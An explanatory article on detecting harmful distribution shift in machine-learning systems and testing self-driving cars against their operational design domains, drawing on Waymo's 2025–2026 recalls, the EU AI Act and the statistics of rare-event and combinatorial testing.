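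A detector that raises few alarms may be insensitive to drift. Maximum mean discrepancy, a test that compares all features jointly, raised almost no false alarms but also missed nearly all the drift that Singh added by shifting people's ages. The KS test detected the strongest age shift on up to 90% of days.

There are reasons to be cautious about Singh's other figures. They come from one data set, and the KS test gave false alarms on an average of only about 0.2 days in 30, when even one test at the 5% level should give them on up to 1.5 days. Singh also says the Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms, but every false-alarm count in the detailed results is the same with and without it.

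Larger batches reduce noise but delay the alarm. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) tested two monitoring packages, Alibi-Detect and NannyML, on satellite images. Detection generally improved with more images per batch, though the improvement varied widely across models and methods. A site that receives 20 images a day would wait ten days to fill a batch of 200.

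### When every single-feature frequency stays the same

Tests on separate features cannot detect a change that affects only their combinations. Take an invented variation on Waterbirds, with these shares:

| | Training | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 49.9% | 25% |
| Waterbird on land | 0.1% | 25% |
| Landbird on water | 0.1% | 25% |
| Landbird on land | 49.9% | 25% |
| **All waterbirds** | 50% | 50% |
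| **All water backgrounds** | 50% | 50% |

The two rare combinations rise from 0.2% to 50% of the images, but each bird and each background still appears in 50% of them. A test that checks only the birds or only the backgrounds will therefore raise an alarm no more often than it would without a shift, even with a million images.

If the model names the bird from the background alone, its accuracy falls from 99.8% on the old data to 50% on the new. It still answers "waterbird" for half the images, so a test on its answers doesn't detect the shift. Logistic regression, which Singh used to tell old data from new, also fails if given the two features without their product. Each feature has the same average in both datasets, so the best fit gives each a weight of zero.

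Counting the combinations in 50 images makes the change obvious, because the expected number of rare ones rises from 0.1 to 25. The averages of single features stay the same, but the average of their product changes, so a moment test with k = 2 would detect the shift.

The difficulty is knowing what to count. A hundred yes-or-no features form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. Checking every pair is not enough, because the combinations of three features can change while the frequencies within each pair stay the same. For instance, 99.8% of the training data could have an even number of "yes" values among three features, spread equally over the four possible combinations. If all eight combinations become equally common once the system is in use, each pair of values still occurs 25% of the time. For photographs, nobody has a complete list of features.

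A search for disagreeing models can find the problem without such a list. A rule based on the bird's shape and a rule based on the background disagree on 0.2% of the training images and 50% of the new ones. Rejectron searches for such pairs, but in a deep network it is not guaranteed to find the second rule.

### Detectors for unusual inputs

An out-of-distribution detector scores how unusual each input looks. The simplest, by Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel, flags an input when the classifier's highest class probability is low. The background model would be as confident about a waterbird on land as about a landbird on land, so this detector would not flag the waterbird.

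Researchers often report a detector's FPR95, which is the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass when the threshold is set to let 95% of familiar inputs pass. That threshold flags the other 5% of familiar inputs, so false alarms can outnumber correct ones when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 inputs are unfamiliar and the detector catches all of them, for a perfect FPR95 of zero. It also flags 4,995 familiar inputs, so only about 2% of its alarms are correct.

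### Estimating accuracy without labels

An accuracy estimate would be more useful than a measure of how much the data has changed. One common method estimates accuracy by averaging the model's confidence on the new data. If the model is calibrated on that data, this average equals its accuracy. In the bird example, the background model was calibrated in training, where its confidence and accuracy were both 99.8%. After the shift, its average confidence is still 99.8%, but half its answers are wrong.

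Another method measures how often several trained copies of a model disagree, which requires no labels. The copies of ResNet-50 that D'Amour and colleagues trained with different random seeds disagreed on far more images in ObjectNet than in the ordinary test set. But the method will miss errors that all the copies make because they learnt the same shortcut.

*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) proves that the change in accuracy depends only on how much probability moves onto the inputs that the model gets wrong, and that no statistic computed without labels can identify those inputs. Every label-free estimate of accuracy therefore needs an assumption, such as calibration, to replace the missing labels.

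The paper studies prior-data fitted networks (PFNs), pretrained models for tables of data, and shows how often a test for difference alarms over harmless shifts. Its main statistic did so on bank marketing, diabetes readmission and credit default data, and on CelebA. Adding a second test, and raising an alarm only when both fired, changed the average results:

| | Main test alone | Both tests |
|---|---|---|
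| Harmless shifts with no alarm | 50% | 83% |
| Harmful shifts with an alarm | 80% | 77% |

Suppose a team meets 100 shifts, of which 80 are harmless. At these rates, the main test alone would raise 40 false alarms and 16 justified ones. Using both tests would produce about 14 false alarms and 15 justified ones, raising the chance that an alarm is justified from 29% to 53%. The combined test still misses nearly a quarter of harmful shifts.

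Harmless and harmful shifts are easier to tell apart when the harm has a recognisable form. *USAD* (2026) describes a detector for images that an attacker has altered slightly to fool a classifier. It flagged under 10% of harmless batches from CIFAR-10.1, a rebuilt test set, and caught every attacked batch. With false alarms limited to 1%, it caught over 99% of attacked batches. This is little evidence of how well a detector would work in a new hospital or a rainy winter, where the harm has no such recognisable form.

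### The cost of an alarm

False alarms use up staff time, and engineers who receive many of them start to ignore the monitor. The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. C. K. Chow introduced a model of abstention in 1957, and *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) applies it to shifted data. In this model, a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and an abstention carries a fixed penalty α, so the system should abstain when the chance of error exceeds α. If the penalty for a doctor's second look is a twentieth of the penalty for a wrong diagnosis, the system should abstain when the chance of error exceeds 5%.

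*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines a shift as harmful when a system's average error since deployment rises too far above its error under normal conditions. Unlike repeated daily tests, the method limits the chance of a false alarm over the entire monitoring period.

A long average reacts slowly, however. Suppose a model's error rate is 1% for 900 days and then rises to 10%, and an alarm goes off when the average since deployment reaches 3%. The alarm goes off about 257 days after the rise, even if the monitor measures each day's error exactly. A shorter window would react sooner, but its estimate would be noisier.

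A few labels can settle many of these cases. If a system checks 100 randomly chosen new inputs against their labels and raises an alarm at five or more errors, a model with 1% error would cause a false alarm about 0.3% of the time, and a model with 10% error would trigger the alarm 98% of the time. Random sampling is less useful for detecting a failure confined to a rare group, because 100 inputs may include none of its members.

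Rabanser and colleagues suggest training a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, then having an expert label the inputs it most confidently classifies as new. If the original model gets these right, the shift is probably harmless. In the bird example, a second classifier able to combine the two features would pick out waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, and the background model would get all of them wrong.

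## How are a real system's operating conditions written down and tested?

A team can monitor for unfamiliar conditions only if it knows which conditions the system is supposed to handle. Makers of self-driving cars write these down in an operational design domain (ODD). The term comes from J3016, the SAE International standard that defines the levels of driving automation. An ODD can limit the system to certain weather, places and times of day, and can require certain kinds of road or traffic to be present or absent.

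A car's automation level determines what should happen when it leaves its ODD. A Level 3 system asks a person in the car to take over, and that person must be ready. A Level 4 system must bring the car to a "minimal risk condition" even if nobody responds, which can mean stopping in the lane, pulling onto the shoulder or driving back to the depot. Only Level 5 has no ODD limits. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, describes its cars as Level 4, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

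J3016 defines the ODD but gives no fixed format for writing one. ISO 34503, an international standard from 2023, supplies a format and sorts the attributes into three branches:

| Branch | Examples of attributes |
|---|---|
| Scenery | Road type, lanes, junctions, tunnels, school zones, roadworks |
| Environmental conditions | Rain, snow, wind, fog, light, satellite positioning |
| Dynamic elements | Types and density of other traffic, emergency vehicles, the car's own speed |

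Each attribute needs values that someone can measure, such as rainfall in millimetres per hour, because "bad weather" is too vague to test a car against. The engineers also decide how to treat unlisted conditions. A restrictive ODD excludes them, and a permissive one includes them. The restrictive kind is more cautious because it excludes a forgotten condition such as volcanic ash, although the car still has to detect the ash.

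### Leaving out a combination

In 2018 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) gave Waymo a permit to test cars with nobody in the driver's seat. According to Automotive Fleet's *California Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2018), the permit allowed driving by day and night on city streets, rural roads and highways with speed limits up to 65 mph, and the cars were equipped to drive in fog. Read literally, such a list allows every combination of its conditions, including driving on a 65 mph highway on a foggy night.

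An ODD can also exclude a combination while keeping each of its values. The team behind the invented car from earlier, whose camera system does badly on wet roads at night, might write:

- **Default:** any condition not listed is outside.
- **Roads:** mapped streets and highways with speed limits up to 65 mph.
- **Light:** day or night.
- **Surface:** dry or wet, but no snow, ice or standing water.
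- **Excluded combination:** night, a wet surface and a speed limit above 40 mph.
- **On leaving:** slow down and take the next exit to a permitted road. If there is none within reach, stop clear of traffic and call for help.

Light, surface and speed each have two values, which makes eight combinations, and this ODD excludes one of them. Without the fifth line, the team would have to ban all night driving, all wet roads or all fast roads, and each ban would exclude four of the eight.

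Applying the exclusion is harder than writing it down. It refers to a wet surface, and a road can stay wet for hours after the rain stops, so a rain sensor alone would let the car back too early. Rain can also start in the middle of a night-time highway trip, which puts the car outside its ODD before it can react. The team therefore also needs a forecast and a margin for forecast error. Even then, the ODD only defines where the car may drive and doesn't prove that the car works in the seven remaining combinations.

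### What European law asks providers to state

The EU's AI Act has a similar requirement for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as software for screening job applicants or judging creditworthiness. Under Article 15, these systems must be appropriately accurate and robust throughout their life. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must state its accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use.

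Article 13 also requires the instructions to state the system's intended purpose, the accuracy that the provider has tested and users can expect, and any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect that accuracy. The provider must also describe known or foreseeable circumstances, including reasonably foreseeable misuse, that may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. Where appropriate, the instructions must give the system's performance for particular groups of people and describe the kind of input data it needs.

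Neither article sets a minimum accuracy or says which metric to use. A provider could declare an average of 98.5% and add that accuracy falls on wet nights. If the provider had never tested the system on wet nights, whether it had to mention them would depend on whether the problem was "foreseeable". An engineer who knows about headlight glare could foresee it, but many combinations of attributes are less obvious. Neither article requires providers to test attributes in combination.

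These duties do not apply yet. The first were due in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts. Articles 13 and 15 would not bind the maker of a robotaxi directly, because Article 2 leaves cars to vehicle-approval law. New rules on AI under that law must take the Act's requirements into account.

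### A school bus and a rule about blocking traffic

In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Three of Waymo's reports describe cars that mishandled particular conditions. None of the three mentions training data, so they are not evidence that the training data lacked these cases.

The first, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), concerns cars that stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm and then drove on too early. Waymo's software has features that keep its cars from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. While a car was waiting, the software sometimes calculated that the car might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved it out of the way.

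These features had been there for some time without causing the problem. The problem began with a release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. Waymo deployed that release widely in mid-September. The first known case occurred on 22 September, and in October engineers found the cause while analysing a rise in such events. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars. It knew of 12 traffic citations related to the defect, and no collisions.

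Testing each rule separately could easily have missed this failure. The car did stop for school buses and keep out of the way of priority vehicles. The failure required both rules to apply at once, together with the new predictions. An ODD would not have helped much either, because a stopped school bus is an ordinary part of city traffic and Waymo did not attribute the failure to unusual weather or road conditions.

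The incidents continued after the update. On 24 November, a week after Waymo completed it, NHTSA emailed the company about 19 cases that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The district had asked Waymo to stop operating at the times when children get on and off the buses, and NHTSA asked whether it would. Such a limit would exclude a combination of place and time from the ODD.

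A later case had a different immediate cause. On 12 January 2026, in clear weather and daylight, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. NTSB investigators found that it then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

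On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether the remedy was adequate. It said it did so because most of the reported incidents had occurred after 17 November 2025, when the update was complete. The query covers 2,895 cars, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo told reporters that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

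The majority is weaker evidence against the update than it sounds. Waymo's cars had used the defective release widely for about two months before the update, and almost a year passed between the update and the query. At a constant monthly rate, about 85% of incidents would have come after the update. The update may well have reduced the rate, but cars kept passing stopped buses, and NHTSA is still investigating why.

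### Flood water on faster roads

The second recall involves the combination of a flooded lane and a faster road. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo reported that its cars might slow down in these conditions, but not stop, for water that could be too deep to cross. On 20 April 2026, an empty car slowed but didn't stop for such water on a road with a 40 mph limit. Its software had detected the water, so better detection alone would not have solved the problem.

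Waymo first responded, on the same day, by narrowing the ODD, which it calls the "approved scope of operation," for all 3,791 affected cars. It used weather-related controls and map changes to exclude additional conditions with an elevated risk of flooding on faster roads. Such restrictions can leave a fast road open in dry weather and a slow street open in the rain.

A company can narrow the ODD within hours, while new software may take weeks, but narrowing the ODD does not fix the defect. NHTSA recorded the remedy as "not supplied" and required Waymo to describe it in an amended report. The restrictions also depend on predicting where water will collect, and those imposed in April were apparently not enough. In May, Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after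 construction zone incidents*.

### Thirteen cars in closed freeway lanes

In November 2025, Waymo widened its operational design domain (ODD) by starting freeway rides in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. The following April, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars get information about closures and respond to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones that marked off a closed lane.

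NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible reasons for the Bay Area entries: the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The second reason resembles the school-bus defect, where one sensible rule also overrode another.

Waymo's new software recognises construction zones better, ranks them above other hazards and slows the car when it may be inside one. The company began installing it on 16 June, resumed some freeway driving on 25 June and had updated all 3,871 affected cars by 29 June.

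Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 south of San Francisco on 5 November. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. According to CBS News, the DMV pointed out that the incidents followed Waymo's corrective actions for similar ones in May.

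Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets, and on 19 November it filed two more recalls. The first covers cars that may enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it, a fault for which Waymo had not finished a remedy, according to *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* in The Straits Times. The second followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer directing traffic, and then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. The two recalls cover all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

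Roadworks are on ISO 34503's list of attributes, so an ODD can exclude them in one line. But a crew can close a lane in minutes, and if the closure is not yet on the map, the car has to recognise the cones. Excluding roadworks therefore depends on the car's ability to recognise them, which is what had failed. Waymo could enforce a broader exclusion immediately by stopping all freeway driving, though this also ended freeway trips that would have met no roadworks.

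A system can have these failures and still have a good average. Potter reports Waymo's claim that its cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. The company also says it serves over half a million trips a week on surface streets alone. At that volume, a failure on one trip in 100,000 would happen about five times a week and have almost no effect on the average.

### Three thousand trials without a failure

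Suppose a team wants to show before release that its car fails in fewer than 0.1% of encounters with some condition. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.1%, this chance drops to 5% at about 3,000 trials. If the car completes 3,000 trials without failing, the team can claim a failure rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence.

Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the number of trials needed is about 3/p for any small p. One failure raises the requirement to about 4,700 trials, and two raise it to about 6,300. If the team changes the software to fix a failure, it has to restart the count, because the earlier trials tested a different version.

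Testing a rare condition through random driving takes far longer. If wet nights on fast roads come up once in 10,000 trips, the team needs 30 million random trips to encounter them 3,000 times. A fleet that makes half a million trips a week would take 60 weeks. By comparison, the software release that introduced the school-bus defect was out for 11 weeks before Waymo began replacing it.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) made the best-known calculation of this kind in *Driving to Safety*. American drivers then had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it does no worse. That would take 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 mph, twelve and a half years.

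### From one condition to all of them

An ODD has many attributes. If it has 20, each with five possible values, there are 190 pairs of attributes and 25 combinations of values for each pair, which makes 4,750 pairs of values. Each trial has a value for every attribute, so it covers 190 of these pairs at once.

In a balanced test, the team sets each feature independently and uses its five values equally often, so any given pair of values for two features occurs in one trial out of 25. The table shows how many trials the team needs to test each combination about 3,000 times.

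| Features in the combination | Number of combinations | Trials in a balanced test |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,750 | 75,000 |
| 3 | 142,500 | 375,000 |
| All 20 | about 9.5 × 10¹³ | about 2.9 × 10¹⁷ |

The first row has too few trials to support 4,750 claims at once, because each claim has a 5% chance of a false pass when the true failure rate is 0.1%. To be 95% confident in all of them together, the team needs about 11,500 failure-free trials per pair, or roughly 290,000 in total.

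A low failure rate for a pair also limits the failure rate of larger combinations, though the limit weakens as they grow. Each triple makes up a fifth of the trials for any pair it contains, so if the pair fails less than 0.1% of the time, the triple must fail less than 0.5% of the time. By the same argument, a combination of four features must fail less than 2.5% of the time, and one of six less than 62.5%. For seven features there is no limit, so the car could fail every time.

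These limits hold only for the balanced mixture of conditions in the test, which will differ from the mixture on the road.

### Covering every pair at least once

If the team only wants to try each pair once, it needs far fewer tests. Software engineers call this pairwise or two-way coverage, and t-way coverage is the same thing for combinations of t features. With two values each for light, surface and speed, four tests cover every pair:

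| Test | Light | Surface | Speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Dry | Low |
| 2 | Day | Wet | High |
| 3 | Night | Dry | High |
| 4 | Night | Wet | Low |

The tests pair night with both surfaces and both speed limits, and the wet surface with both speed limits. But no test has a wet surface, night and a high speed limit, the combination that the invented ODD excludes. Only three-way coverage guarantees a test of that combination, and with three features it requires all eight tests.

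The savings are much larger with many features. For 20 features with five values each, 45 well-chosen tests cover all 4,750 pairs of values, and 1,478 can cover all 142,500 triples. That many tests are enough for the triples because a random set of 1,478 misses fewer than one triple on average, so at least one such set must miss none.

The argument for testing only small combinations of conditions comes from records of software faults. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) counted how many conditions had to occur together to trigger each fault. The table gives the share of faults that required at most the stated number of conditions.

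| Software | 1 condition | 2 | 3 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66% | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| Web browser | 29% | 76% | 95% | 100% |
| Web server | 42% | 70% | 89% | 100% |
| NASA database | 68% | 93% | 98% | 100% |

Testing all pairs would therefore have exposed 70% to 97% of these faults. But the records contain only faults that somebody found, and faults that need many conditions at once are harder to find.

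These figures may apply only partly to machine learning. A fault in ordinary code usually appears every time its conditions occur, so one test is enough to expose it. A neural network may handle most images of a wet night correctly but fail on some. In the 45 tests, each pair occurs about twice on average. If the car fails 1% of the time on a pair, two tests would miss the problem 98% of the time.

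A team can also measure the coverage of data it already has by counting how many pairs occur at least once. This reveals missing pairs, and combinations missing from training deserve particular suspicion. But a pair counts as covered even if it occurs only once. The invented car's 10,000 test photographs would score 100% for light and surface, even though only about ten show a wet night. Requiring a minimum number of examples per pair is more informative.

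The larger limitation is that the list of features can omit conditions that matter. The school-bus defect depended on whether the software calculated that the car was in the way, which is an internal state rather than an attribute of the road or weather. Even complete three-way coverage of an ODD's attributes might never have produced that state alongside a stopped school bus. The team could add such states to the list, but only if it suspected that they mattered.

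### Going to where the condition is

Once a team suspects a particular combination of conditions, it can look for it deliberately. If wet nights on fast roads make up one trip in 10,000, the team can send drivers out when rain is due and need only 3,000 trials instead of 30 million. In some cases, it can put cameras where the rare event happens. According to the NTSB account, the school bus that the Waymo car passed in January carried cameras to record vehicles that ignore its stop arms. A few dozen such buses may record more encounters with stopped school buses than a large fleet of robotaxis on random trips.

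The trials still have to be independent, which is hard to arrange for targeted tests. Suppose the drivers record 100 encounters on each of 30 wet nights, for 3,000 in all. Encounters on one night share the same rain, the same roads and perhaps the same dirty lens. In the worst case, all the encounters in a night succeed or fail together, so the team has only 30 independent trials. By the rule of three, it can then rule out only failure rates above about 10%, instead of the 0.1% that 3,000 independent trials would allow. Spreading the same effort over more nights, cities and cars would give much better evidence.

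A team also cannot safely collect all the data it needs. It should not send a car into deep water at 40 mph or have children cross in front of one. It can stage a lane closure on a test track, but its staff choose where the cones go, and the entries that surprised Waymo happened in real roadworks.

### What simulation can settle

A simulator can produce dangerous and rare combinations of conditions on demand. If half of its runs include the one-in-10,000 condition, 6,000 runs provide 3,000 encounters with it. The team can still estimate the overall failure rate by importance weighting.

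Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) took this further in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. They trained the simulated cars around the vehicle under test to make dangerous moves when these were most likely to reveal a weakness, then weighted the results to correct for the extra danger. This made the evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than simulating ordinary traffic. The correction depends on an accurate model of ordinary traffic.

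Researchers can measure whether results in a simulator hold up outside it. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020) tested the same navigation programs in a simulated room and on a robot in a real copy of it. With the simulator settings of a public competition, the correlation between success rates in simulation and in reality was only 0.18, mainly because the programs had learnt to slide along walls, which the simulator allowed but the real robot could not do. After the researchers adjusted the settings, the correlation rose to 0.844.

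That experiment covered one indoor robot, but the same fault could affect any system trained or tuned in the simulator used to test it. Some failures are much easier to simulate than others. The school-bus case involved a conflict between two rules, which a simulator can reproduce without realistic images as long as the other vehicles behave plausibly. Simulating headlight glare on a wet road, or flood water of uncertain depth, requires an accurate model of what the sensors would record. Waymo validated its school-bus update before deploying it, but its recall report doesn't describe the tests, so outsiders can't tell whether a better simulation would have caught the later cases.

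A failure in simulation is therefore more informative than a pass. If the simulated car drives into a closed lane, engineers can recreate the scene on a track and find out in a few trials whether the real car does the same. If the simulated car passes 3,000 runs, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.1% on its failure rate, but only in the simulator. To apply that limit to the real road, the team would have to show that the simulated and real failure rates differ by much less than 0.1 percentage points, which takes about as many real trials as the simulator was supposed to save.

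A team that can't get enough evidence for a combination can still exclude it from the ODD, as Waymo tried to do with floods. The car or its operators then have to recognise the excluded condition in time, and the team has to test that ability too. To show that the car or its operators miss the condition less than once in 1,000 times, the team again needs 3,000 trials.
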